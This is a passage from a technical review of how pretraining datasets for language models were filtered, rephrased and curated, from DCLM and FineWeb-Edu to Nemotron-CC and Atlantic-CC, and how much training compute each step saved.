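| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

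This design lets DCLM's filtering experiments isolate the effect of one change better than any other step in the series of datasets. FineWeb differs from RefinedWeb in its crawls, deduplication and filters, so any of these could explain a gap between them. DCLM's comparison of filters keeps the candidate pages, text extraction and training the same, so only the filter or chance variation between runs can explain a difference in scores. Li and colleagues could not do enough repeat runs to measure that variation well, so gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one filter is better than another.

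Results from the small runs also help predict results from the larger ones. Across ten curation methods, scores at 412 million parameters correlated at 0.84 with scores in the 138-billion-token run at 6.9 billion parameters, and scores at 2.8 billion parameters correlated at 0.98. An entrant can therefore reject a poor idea using 26 GPU-hours instead of 3,700.

The team ran 416 baseline experiments. One group of them compared seven further filters on pages that had passed RefinedWeb's rules, using the 1.4-billion-parameter set-up.

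| Filter | 22 core tasks | All 53 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond RefinedWeb's steps | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| PageRank: keep pages that other pages link to | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| Remove pages with similar meaning | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Ask a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Keep text that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 | 15.0 |
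| Keep text where the right word is among a model's top guesses | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText classifier | 30.2 | 15.4 |

The best filter was one of the simplest, a fastText classifier that uses single words and pairs of words. But a classifier trained on text embeddings did slightly worse than no filter, so using a trained classifier doesn't guarantee better data.

The benefit of filtering depended on which documents the classifier was given as examples of good text. Earlier projects had mostly used Wikipedia, books or pages upvoted on Reddit. Li and colleagues instead combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by OpenAI's GPT-4, with highly rated posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They trained the classifier on about 200,000 of these documents and as many random web pages. In the 138-billion-token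 set-up, keeping the 10% of pages this classifier ranked highest gave a core score of 41.0. Using a GPT-3-style mix of Wikipedia, books and upvoted pages as the good examples gave 37.5, and using Wikipedia alone gave 35.7. RefinedWeb, which used no quality classifier, scored 36.9 in the same set-up.

Stricter filtering also helped at this size. Keeping the top 10% of pages gave a score of 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. DCLM used the 10% threshold and applied the classifier to the whole pool, which produced the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

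Adding curated sources no longer helped once a classifier had filtered the web text. When a third of the training text came from Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and a question-and-answer site, the core score rose by 2.2 points with C4 as the web text and by 1.4 with RefinedWeb, but fell by 1.2 with DCLM-Baseline. The average page that the classifier kept was apparently at least as useful for these tasks as the curated text. However, the tasks mostly test language understanding, and the DCLM team did add code and mathematics to its largest run.

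### How much compute DCLM saved

A model trained on RefinedWeb scored 36.9. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 31.1 with 1.4 billion parameters and 44.1 with 6.9 billion, so RefinedWeb's score lies 45% of the way between them. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline would reach 36.9 with about 10²¹ FLOP. The RefinedWeb model used 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, so DCLM-Baseline's compute multiplier over RefinedWeb is nearly 6.

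The classifier accounts for only part of this. In the 1.4-billion-parameter set-up, RefinedWeb scored 25.1 and DCLM's own version of the same rules and deduplication scored 27.5. Adding the classifier raised the score to 30.2, a gain of 2.7 points. DCLM-Baseline gains about 2.8 points for each doubling of compute, so the classifier alone improved the score about as much as doubling compute.

DCLM-Baseline also did better than FineWeb-Edu when Li and colleagues trained the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on each. With 138 billion tokens, DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1 on the core tasks, 38.3% on MMLU and 25.0 on all 53 tasks. FineWeb-Edu, with 276 billion tokens, scored 41.9, 37.3% and 24.5. The multiplier is therefore above 2 on all three measures, and extending either dataset's trend puts it near 3 on the core tasks. The comparison somewhat favors DCLM because its developers had used these tasks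 to choose their filter.

In the project's best-known result, from a much larger run, a model with about 7 billion parameters scored 64% on MMLU after training on 2.6 trillion tokens. The previous best model with fully open data, MAP-Neo, had scored 57% after 4.5 trillion tokens. DCLM's model beat it by 6.6 points with 40% less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose training data is secret, scored 66% with 6.6 times as much compute as DCLM's model.

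This result is harder to interpret than the small experiments because MAP-Neo has its own training recipe and DCLM's large run didn't rely on filtered web text alone. Li and colleagues also mixed in a code dataset and a mathematics dataset, made 30% of the text in the final phase mathematical, and averaged the weights of two versions of the model. The run confirms that a model trained mainly on DCLM-Baseline can compete with good models of its day, but the fixed set-ups give a better estimate of what the data contributed.

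Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the scores. The team searched DCLM-Baseline for questions from MMLU and HellaSwag that appeared along with one of their answer options, removed them and trained again. The MMLU score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% and HellaSwag from 77.9% to 78.4%.

### What the scores measure

Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether these filters work by finding web pages similar to the good examples. They trained 350-million-parameter models using several sets of good examples and many levels of strictness. As the filter became stricter, scores on the easier ARC questions generally rose, but the models' loss on the good examples themselves fell at first and then rose again. With some of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered data predicted the good examples worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

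Nait Saada and colleagues trace this to the ratio in the classifier's score. A strict filter keeps pages that are unlike the ordinary web, and these resemble only the part of the good set that is also unlike it. To check this, the researchers split one good set, a collection of scientific articles and blog posts, into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved the models' predictions on the highest-scoring groups and worsened their predictions on the lowest. The highest-scoring groups were also the most similar to the ARC questions, which would explain why benchmark scores rose anyway.

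Style affects the scores too. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in Wikipedia's style, with instructions to preserve the information. The average grade from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6% to 7% of the pages rose above the cutoff. The problem may come partly from the large model that supplied the grades used to train the classifier. When people graded 100 pages by the same criteria, their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the large model's, although the researchers had picked pages whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting.

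"Quality" here therefore has a narrower meaning than usual, and whether it matches human judgment is a separate question from whether it saves compute. Li and colleagues found that human ratings of pages were of little help in choosing training data. Reflection AI had more success with human judgments. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* tests both public classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult pages that staff had labeled good or bad. DCLM's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's did so 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. Reflection then trained its own classifier on labels from a language model that it had checked against human labels of this kind. The new classifier got 91% right, and the English web text it selected gave 1.35 times the compute efficiency of DCLM's selection. The two findings may differ because Reflection measured efficiency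 by loss on general web text, while Li and colleagues used benchmarks.

### The cost of discarding most of the text

FineWeb-Edu contains less than 9% of FineWeb's tokens. DCLM kept 19.9% of the pages in its original pool after rule-based filtering, 13.7% after deduplication and 1.4% after applying the classifier.

Much of the text that DCLM's classifier discarded must have had some value. The classifier removed 90% of pages, which would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 if those pages had been useless, but the actual factor was about 2. RefinedWeb's rules mostly removed junk, whereas a strict classifier also removes usable pages so that the model trains on better ones, which is worthwhile only while enough better pages remain.

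DCLM's competition understates the drawback of discarding text, because in every set-up the pool is 57 times as large as the training run. An entrant can discard 98% of the text and still never repeat a page. Large commercial runs have no such surplus. Matching that ratio for Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens would take a pool of nearly 1,400 trillion, almost six times the size of DCLM's. At 20 tokens per parameter, FineWeb-Edu's 1.3 trillion tokens are enough for a model with 65 billion parameters, and DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion are enough for one with 190 billion. To train larger models at that ratio, developers must repeat text, add other sources or filter less strictly. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) describes experiments in which the unfiltered pool went from the worst dataset to the best as compute increased.

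According to *GneissWeb* (2025), lowering FineWeb-Edu's minimum grade from 3 to 2 increases the dataset from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion. For Nemotron-CC, released in 2024, Nvidia instead rephrased discarded pages into usable text.

Classifier filtering takes comparatively little compute. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours, less than a single run in DCLM's largest set-up. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* estimates that the whole FineWeb project, including all its test models, used roughly 80,000 GPU-hours, or 1.6% of the 5 million in a representative large training run.

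### Cheaper tests and less waste

Developers still had to choose their good examples largely by judgment, since each test of a new set meant training another model. Wang and colleagues, at the Chinese company ModelBest and Tsinghua University, looked for a test that needed less computation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model once on 1.1 trillion tokens, then tested each candidate text by continuing the training for 10 billion tokens with the candidate as 30% of the mixture. A candidate is considered good if it raises the scores more than the usual mixture does. Each test takes about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 1,200 for training a model on 100 billion tokens from scratch.

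With this test, the team selected good examples from several sources, including textbooks, pages that a language model had graded above 4, and the instruction and forum data that DCLM had used. They drew bad examples from many web datasets instead of one, and trained a fastText classifier on 600,000 documents. Filtering FineWeb with this classifier produced Ultra-FineWeb, which has about 1 trillion English tokens. After training on 100 billion tokens, models averaged 42.3 across nine benchmarks with FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 with Ultra-FineWeb.

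Ultra-FineWeb kept most of FineWeb-Edu's gains on school-type questions without its losses elsewhere. On the common-sense test, it scored 36.5, compared with 34.3 for FineWeb and 31.5 for FineWeb-Edu. Retraining the classifier on its own selections helped by about a point the first time, but not after that. Keeping only pages that several classifiers accepted raised the average to 46.3 but discarded even more text.

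The shortcut measures what a page adds to a model that has already read a trillion tokens, which may differ from what a model would learn from the same page at the start of training. Wang and colleagues checked it against full training runs only for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, where the results followed similar trends. *Data Science and Technology Towards AGI Part I* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team has since enlarged the English dataset to 1.8 trillion tokens.

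*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve the data while keeping more of it. Earlier pipelines often reject a whole page because of a few bad lines, so FLUX deletes only those lines. It then applies two fastText classifiers and accepts a page if either one scores it highly enough. One is DCLM's classifier with a stricter cutoff. The other identifies pages similar to practice questions from the nine benchmarks the team uses for evaluation. From one Common Crawl release, FLUX keeps 50 billion tokens, while DCLM's pipeline keeps 40 billion.

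The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens from each pipeline. FLUX averaged 51.9 on the nine benchmarks, DCLM 50.5 and FineWeb 48.8. The FLUX model matched DCLM's final score after about 39 billion tokens, using 34.4% less compute, which is a compute multiplier of 1.5.

Some of that saving may not carry over to other tasks, because one classifier targets the benchmarks used in the comparison. The evidence for the line-by-line cleaning is clearer. Before either pipeline applied a classifier, a 530-million-parameter model scored 45.5 when trained on FLUX's text and 44.4 when trained on DCLM's, and FLUX had about 10% more tokens left. Gowtham and colleagues tested only English text and models of up to 3 billion parameters.

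Reflection replaced the single strict cutoff for its English web text with graded sampling. It kept the top 45% of tokens by classifier score and repeated the highest-scoring ones up to about twice, with fewer repeats for lower-scoring pages. In its experiments, this was about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the same text evenly.

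## What did rewriting and language-model curation add, from Nemotron-CC to Atlantic-CC?

Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 12 times the size of FineWeb-Edu and four times the size of DCLM-Baseline. About 80% of each dataset is near-duplicate text, so they hold far less unique text than their sizes indicate. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) put the unique text at 0.2 trillion tokens in FineWeb-Edu and 1 trillion in DCLM-Baseline. Their 15-trillion-token training run at Nvidia used 7.2 trillion tokens from their web dataset. If those tokens had come from DCLM-Baseline instead, the model would have trained on each unique passage about seven times on average, and with FineWeb-Edu 36 times. Earlier research had found that returns diminish after about four passes over the same data.

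Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens from 99 Common Crawl snapshots. Of these, 4.4 trillion are original text left after deduplication across all the snapshots, and a language model wrote the other 1.9 trillion. Su and colleagues reached this size by combining several classifiers, applying fewer hand-written rules to good text, and rephrasing the best and worst pages.

### Keeping more of the good text

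Quality classifiers often select different pages. In one snapshot, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers between them selected 11.4 million documents as high quality, but both selected only 10% of those. A developer who uses only one classifier therefore discards many pages that the other would keep.

Su and colleagues combined three classifiers. One was DCLM's, and the other two had the same design as FineWeb-Edu's but were trained on grades from different large language models. Each classifier ranks all the documents and divides them into twenty equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. Documents with a final score of 19 hold 12.6% of the tokens. They would make up 5% of the documents if the classifiers always agreed on the top group, and 15% if they never did.

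The team then tested how useful each group was for training, much as ModelBest later tested candidate texts for Ultra-FineWeb. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% of the way through its training and trained it for 50 billion more tokens, 34% of them from the group under test. They used the results to merge the twenty groups into five quality levels.

Combining classifiers helped mainly by more than doubling the supply of high-quality text, without a clear loss of quality. The combination labeled 25% of the text as high quality, while DCLM's classifier labeled 11% and FineWeb-Edu's 8%. On nine tasks, models trained on these selections averaged 59.4 for the combination, 58.4 for DCLM's and 59.0 for FineWeb-Edu's. The one-point lead over DCLM's comes entirely from a test of social reasoning, on which the model trained on DCLM's selection scored 33.9, about the same as guessing,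 and the one trained on the combined selection scored 45.7. The DCLM model averaged slightly higher across the other eight tasks.

Hand-written rules were also discarding good pages. In a sample of 13 snapshots, Nvidia's usual filters removed 18% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly. Su and colleagues stopped applying these filters to high-quality text and kept them for the rest. They also switched from Trafilatura to jusText for text extraction. Together, the two changes increased the high-quality text in the sample from 80 billion to 127 billion tokens. With jusText, a model scored 57.5 on MMLU when only the lower-quality training text was filtered, compared with 54.1 when all of it was. The average on the other tests hardly changed (60.6 and 60.9).

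### Rephrasing the best and the worst pages

Su and colleagues at Nvidia took the idea of rephrasing web pages from WRAP, a 2024 method by Pratyush Maini and others that uses a fairly small language model to restate them in a cleaner style. A small model can do this because the facts are already on the page. The Nvidia team used Mistral NeMo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, and gave it different instructions for good and bad pages.

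Low-scoring pages tend to contain errors and clutter, so the model rewrote them in the style of Wikipedia. High-scoring pages are usually well written already, and for these the team wanted several different texts that conveyed the same facts, so that a long training run would repeat each page less often.

| Source text | Instruction to the model | Resulting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality (403 billion tokens) | Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | 336 billion |
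| High quality (451 billion tokens) | Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | 373 billion |
| High quality | Write varied questions with answers | 500 billion |
| High quality | Condense into a clear passage | 158 billion |
| High quality | Extract the knowledge and ignore the rest | 304 billion |
| High quality | List the key facts | 203 billion |

The high-quality text yielded 1.54 trillion tokens, 3.4 times its original count. Some of these tokens may be copied from the source pages, since the team attached the questions and answers to their source passages. The model tended to leave out details from long texts, so the team first split each page into segments, which were shorter than 512 tokens for the Wikipedia style. They later deleted unfinished outputs and stock opening phrases. They didn't rephrase medium-quality pages because they lacked the time and computing power.

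To measure the effect of rephrasing, Su and colleagues trained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each and made two comparisons. In the first, replacing low-quality pages with rewritten versions raised the average score by 1.5 points, although the MMLU score fell from 48.2 to 47.1. They suggest that such losses may come from false statements introduced by the rewriting, but they did not check the new text for accuracy. In the second, one model trained on the best documents eight times, while the other trained on them four times and used the remaining tokens for rewritten text. The model with rewritten text scored 0.9 points higher.

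### Nemotron-CC in short and long runs

For the main comparison, Su and colleagues again trained 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens. The web dataset being tested made up 73% of the tokens, and a fixed mixture of code, papers, books and other sources made up the rest.

| Web dataset | Unique original tokens | Synthetic tokens | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.2 trillion | none | 42.9 | 53.2 |
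| DCLM-Baseline | 1.0 trillion | none | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, complete | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality part | 0.6 trillion | 0.5 trillion | 59.0 | 60.1 |

The complete dataset roughly matches DCLM-Baseline and has more than four times as much unique original text. About nine-tenths of the high-quality part's lead over DCLM-Baseline comes from four tests: MMLU, the two sets of ARC science questions and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The lead on HellaSwag is only 0.3 points. Nearly half of the tokens in the high-quality part come from the question-and-answer instruction, so the model may have learned the format of the four tests as well as more facts.

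Su and colleagues compared the model they trained on 15 trillion tokens with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same number of parameters and training tokens. Nvidia's model scored 70.3 on MMLU and Meta's scored 65.3. Across all ten tests, Nvidia's model averaged 64.7 and Meta's averaged 64.2, and without MMLU both averaged 64.1. This comparison can't isolate the effect of Nemotron-CC, because Meta's data is secret and more than half of Nvidia's training tokens came from other sources. It does show that developers can train on open web data and rewritten text at this scale and match a leading model of that size from 2024.

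### Later releases and BeyondWeb

Nvidia reports that the next version, Nemotron-CC-v2, adds eight snapshots from 2024 and 2025 and uses a newer model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for the rephrasing. It also includes questions and answers translated into 15 languages. A companion dataset of 133 billion tokens covers mathematics. To build it, Nvidia used the text-only browser Lynx and a language model to preserve equations and code that ordinary extraction often damages. Hall (2026), in *There is no posttraining data commons*, cites a later release, v2.1, as an example of how open models still rely on Common Crawl, while the largest developers seem to have moved to their own crawlers.

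These releases changed several things at once, so they provide little evidence about which kinds of rephrasing help. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, investigated this in *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper on its own method. The method takes high-quality pages from DCLM and rewrites them in several ways, such as turning them into questions and answers, making their tone more instructive or packing the information more densely.

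DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens and 3- and 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens each, then tested them on 14 benchmarks. One baseline was RedPajama alone, which has had little curation. The other baselines took 60% of their tokens from random RedPajama text and 40% from synthetic text. The synthetic text came from Nemotron-CC's rewritten high-quality pages, from WRAP's question-and-answer method, or from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that a language model wrote on assigned topics.

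Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.7 when trained on BeyondWeb, 61.1 on the mixture with Nvidia's text, 58.6 on Cosmopedia, 58.4 on WRAP and 56.6 on RedPajama. The BeyondWeb model matched the RedPajama model's final score after 23.2 billion tokens and the Nvidia mixture's after 66.2 billion. The compute multipliers are therefore 7.7 over RedPajama and 2.7 over the Nvidia mixture, not counting the compute used for rewriting.

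DatologyAI had a commercial interest in showing a large lead, and the choice of baselines made BeyondWeb's lead larger. RedPajama had already done worse than RefinedWeb in DCLM's tests, so ordinary filtering could have produced some of the gain behind the 7.7 multiplier over RedPajama. The 2.7 multiplier is over a mix of Nvidia's rewritten text and barely curated pages, and the lead over Nemotron-CC as a whole could be smaller. The WRAP baseline also started from worse pages than BeyondWeb did.

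The company's smaller experiments are more informative. They used a 1-billion-parameter model and 20 billion training tokens. Half of those tokens were the same good web text in every run, and only the other half changed.

| Other half of the training text | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5 |
| Random web text | 45.6 |
| Summaries of the good text | 46.7 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1 |
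| Random web text, rephrased | 48.6 |
| The good text, rephrased | 49.2 |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4 |

Rephrasing random pages added 3.0 points over using them unchanged, and rephrasing good pages added 3.7 points over repeating them. So when good pages are scarce, it seems better to rephrase them than to repeat them or to rephrase worse pages.

Summaries did nearly as well as Cosmopedia, which suggests that much of Cosmopedia's benefit comes from packing more information into each token. The gains may also come from the format of the text, since many tests consist of questions and less than 3% of web text is conversational. When DatologyAI tested this by increasing the share of natural conversations and question-and-answer pages, scores improved a little, but the benefit soon leveled off. Variety mattered more in long training runs, where a single way of rewriting brought diminishing returns.

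Rewriting did not require a powerful model. Models from different families gave similar results, and 8-billion-parameter models were only slightly better than 3-billion-parameter ones. A model's general ability was also a poor predictor of how well it would rewrite.

### From extraction tools to written specifications

In Nemotron-CC, the language model rewrites pages only after ordinary tools have extracted their text, so it can't recover anything those tools lost, such as equations or the structure of tables. *AICC* (2025) addresses this with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that labels the parts of each page to extract. Its dataset has 7.3 trillion tokens. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) uses a simpler method, running Trafilatura, jusText and a third tool, Resiliparse, in parallel. This yields substantially more data than relying on one of them and doesn't require a model to write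 anything.

*ReScraper* (2026) combines extraction and filtering in one small language model. The model receives all the visible text of a page, with each line numbered, and first removes menus and footers. It then either keeps the remaining text unchanged, deletes some of it, discards the whole page, or writes a replacement. Only the replacements add wording that the page's author didn't write.

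Atlantic-CC, from December 2026, began with a similar approach but had a much larger aim. In *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs*, Liang (2026) replaced both extraction and filtering with a large language model that follows a plain-language specification of useful training data. The model reads each page's raw HTML and either turns it into training text or rejects it. Liang calls this method GC-LLM. With GC-LLM, a developer who wants a different kind of text can rewrite the instructions instead of finding new examples and training another classifier, as DCLM's approach requires.

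From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, GC-LLM produced 13.5 times as many training tokens as DCLM's pipeline and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's. Removing the classifier from DCLM's pipeline would increase its yield about tenfold. GC-LLM yields even more than that, so it probably also keeps text that DCLM loses during extraction, rule-based filtering or deduplication.

The two ratios imply that Nemotron-CC's pipeline yields about ten times as much as DCLM's. Su and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 4.4 for unique original text and 6.3 when synthetic text is included. The difference may arise because their figures compare finished datasets built from different crawls, but yields also depend heavily on how each team treats duplicates.

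The extra text was also better for training. Liang trained models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters and measured their bits per byte on two evaluation suites. Models trained on GC-LLM's text had lower bits per byte than those trained on DCLM's or Nemotron-CC's, by up to 12.9%. Earlier filters had usually improved quality by keeping less text, while GC-LLM improved quality and kept more.

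Converting the 12.9% reduction into a compute multiplier would require knowing how quickly bits per byte fall with compute on these suites. If they fell with the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found for loss, the reduction would be equivalent to using (1/0.871)^(1/0.05), or about 16 times the compute. With an exponent of 0.1, the multiplier would be about 4. A typical multiplier would be lower, since 12.9% is the largest reduction in the comparisons.

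Running a large language model on billions of raw pages takes a lot of compute, so Liang trained much smaller models to imitate GC-LLM's decisions. These models form GC-Cascade, which consists of a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a BERT model with 68 million. In a cascade, the fastest model can remove the clearest failures so that the slower ones have fewer pages to process. GC-Cascade matches GC-LLM on 94.6% of decisions to keep or reject a page.

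Surprisingly, GC-Cascade worked better than the large model it imitates, lowering the best bits per byte for the 1-billion and 2.9-billion-parameter models by a further 5.3% to 9.1%. One possible reason is that the cascade's small models average out some of the large model's inconsistent decisions. Another is that the cascade may stay closer to the page's own wording, because BERT models usually label existing text rather than write new text.

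Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, and released the code and models needed to reproduce it. The dataset has 17.1 trillion tokens, 2.7 times as many as Nemotron-CC. That is enough to train a model with 855 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter, or for a 15-trillion-token run without a second pass.

### Selecting text and generating it

C4, FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline contain only text selected from the web, so the compute multiplier measures how much better the later selections were. Rephrasing adds new text written by a model trained on trillions of tokens, and some of what that model learned may end up in the dataset. The gains from Nemotron-CC and BeyondWeb could therefore come from better curation or from knowledge transferred from existing models.

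Several of DatologyAI's results support the first reading. The benefit nearly leveled off once the rewriting model reached 3 billion parameters. If the gain came mainly from that model's own knowledge, larger models should have helped a good deal more. What the model had to write made a much bigger difference, with 3.7 points separating plain summaries from BeyondWeb. Nvidia also instructed its model to preserve the facts on the page and not to supply its own. On this reading, rephrasing helps for the same reason as removing menus and repeated lines, which is that the model being trained learns more from each token.

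But DatologyAI ran an experiment that supports the second reading. The company cut each paragraph in half and trained one model on both halves, which came to 20 billion tokens. It trained another on the second halves and on continuations that an 8-billion-parameter language model had written for them. Both models scored 46.2, while a model trained on repeated second halves scored 45.5. The invented continuations were as useful as 10 billion tokens of real text, although their content did not come from the source pages. DatologyAI acknowledges that the writing model may have added knowledge from its own, much larger training set.

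The transfer predates rephrasing, since Llama 3 70B's grades had already shaped FineWeb-Edu. But a grade affects only whether a page stays, while a rewritten page can contain facts, explanations and errors that weren't in the original. Atlantic-CC may be closer to FineWeb-Edu than to Nemotron-CC in this respect. If its cascade mostly copies passages from the pages it accepts, a language model selected the text in the final dataset but wrote little of it.

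The difference also affects what a compute multiplier can measure. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish curation that lets a model reach the same performance with less data from curation that raises the performance it can ultimately attain. They show that when the uncurated training text already matches the target, curation can only speed up learning. It can raise the final level only if the two differ, which developers can detect by comparing the model's loss on each. Their analysis covers selecting and mixing text, but ordinary web pages also differ from question-answering tests, and rephrasing can fill that gap with text the web lacks. A model trained on the old dataset might then never reach the new score, however much compute it had, in which case the multiplier would have no finite value.

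Data researchers deserve some credit on both readings, since someone had to work out which instructions produce useful text. On the second reading, though, part of the gain comes from the compute and data used to train the rewriting model. Curation research alone could not have produced Nemotron-CC in 2019, because no model could yet rewrite web pages well enough. Su and colleagues describe the process as a "flywheel", in which better data leads to better models, which produce better data.

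Researchers could separate the two effects by training the rewriting model only on the web text available to the final model. Any gain from rewriting would then have to come from better use of that text. DatologyAI's experiments hold the source documents fixed, but the rewriting models were trained on far more text than those documents.

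## How much compute did six years of better datasets save?

In the most direct estimate, Patel and Han found that a model trained on a 2025 dataset reached a given benchmark score with about a twelfth of the compute that the same recipe needed on a 2019 dataset. Their runs were small and their tests were easy, but they trained on every dataset in the same way. The papers that introduced the datasets used different baselines, tests and model sizes, so multiplying their results together does not give a reliable total.

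### Why separate multipliers do not combine

The total varies widely depending on which published figures are combined. On DCLM's core tasks, DCLM-Baseline had a compute multiplier of nearly 6 over RefinedWeb. Splitting that step into three gives 35, the product of the multipliers from RefinedWeb to FineWeb (perhaps 1.3), from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu (about 9 on MMLU) and from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-Baseline (about 3). Most of the discrepancy arises because the multiplier for the middle step comes from MMLU alone. On HellaSwag, it is below 1.

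Using a single benchmark would not be enough to fix this, because a multiplier can also change with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore writes it as a function f(C), where C is the compute used with the older method. Suppose f₁ describes the step from an old dataset to a middle one, and f₂ the step from the middle one to a new one. The multiplier for both steps together is

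f(C) = f₁(C) × f₂(C / f₁(C)).

So the second multiplier has to come from runs on the middle dataset that used C/f₁(C), the compute still needed after the first saving. Published multipliers rarely meet this condition. RefinedWeb's multiplier of about 3 over The Pile comes from a RefinedWeb run of roughly 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Extending the comparison to DCLM-Baseline requires a multiplier measured against a RefinedWeb run with the same compute, but DCLM's figure of nearly 6 comes from a RefinedWeb run with 35 times as much.

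The multiplier depends just as much on the baseline. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a method that scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trains a small classifier to predict those scores for the rest. The paper fits scaling curves to more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, and reports a compute multiplier for BETR of 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline and 4.7 over unfiltered data. Dividing these figures is reasonable because they come from the same experiments, and it gives DCLM-Baseline a multiplier of about 2.2 over unfiltered data. That is much less than its multiplier of nearly 6 over RefinedWeb, even though RefinedWeb had already been filtered by rules and deduplicated, probably because "unfiltered" here means text that no classifier had filtered. If so, 2.2 agrees well with DCLM's own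 experiments, in which adding the classifier helped about as much as doubling compute.

The ranking of two datasets can also change during training. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes a dataset built mostly from permissively licensed text, with a large amount of instruction and reasoning material. In one of its comparisons, the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC overtook MixtureVitae only after about 260 billion tokens, so stopping at 200 billion would have reversed the ranking. Repetition can also change the ranking. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, argue that curation must account for the compute budget, because the best web data becomes less useful each time a model repeats it.

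The training recipe can also affect the gap between two datasets. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025) checked its training method against models that Hugging Face had released with FineWeb. Both groups trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on C4 and on FineWeb-Edu, and the scores below are averages over the same eight tests.

| Training set-up | C4 | FineWeb-Edu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
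| Hugging Face, 350 billion tokens | 50.6 | 54.1 | 3.5 |
| open-sci-ref, 300 billion tokens | 54.8 | 54.9 | 0.1 |

FineWeb-Edu looks clearly better than C4 with Hugging Face's models, but with the other group's models, five years of dataset work appears to have brought no gain on this average. In the second group's results, FineWeb-Edu was still far ahead on the ARC science questions, but C4 led by 5 points on HellaSwag and 7 on LAMBADA, which cancelled out that lead. These are single runs, so some of the difference between the two groups' results may be chance.

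### Seven datasets and seven model recipes

Patel and Han avoided most of these problems by running all the comparisons themselves. They chose one public dataset and one published model recipe for each year from 2019 to 2025. The datasets range from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and include GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX.

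Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, each about 3.2 times the one before. The largest budget is only half the compute of DCLM's smallest set-up. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, a context of 2,048 tokens and batches of 262,144 tokens. At each budget, they picked the best of several model sizes before scoring the models on OLMES.

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a badly chosen one makes a recipe look worse than it is. For most recipes, Patel and Han tested a range of learning rates at five combinations of model size and tokens per parameter, then fitted a formula to predict the best rate for every other run. For OLMo 2, they used the rule its developers had published for small models. Patel and Han did not tune the other settings as thoroughly, and they expect the true uncertainty for the model recipes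 to be larger than their error bars.

Each multiplier comes from curves of score against compute, compared at the score that the reference dataset or recipe reached at a given budget. Each point on these curves combines at least three runs with different random seeds. The error bars come from repeating the whole calculation many times with simulated noise, and the ranges in the table are one standard deviation either way. The six-year ranges and the doublings are calculated from the published figures.

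| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Multiplier per year | Multiplier over six years | Equivalent doublings of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 1.51 (1.45–1.57) | 12.0 (9.3–15) | 3.6 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 (1.19–1.29) | 3.7 (2.8–4.6) | 1.9 |
| Both | 1.57 (1.49–1.65) | 15 (11–20) | 3.9 |

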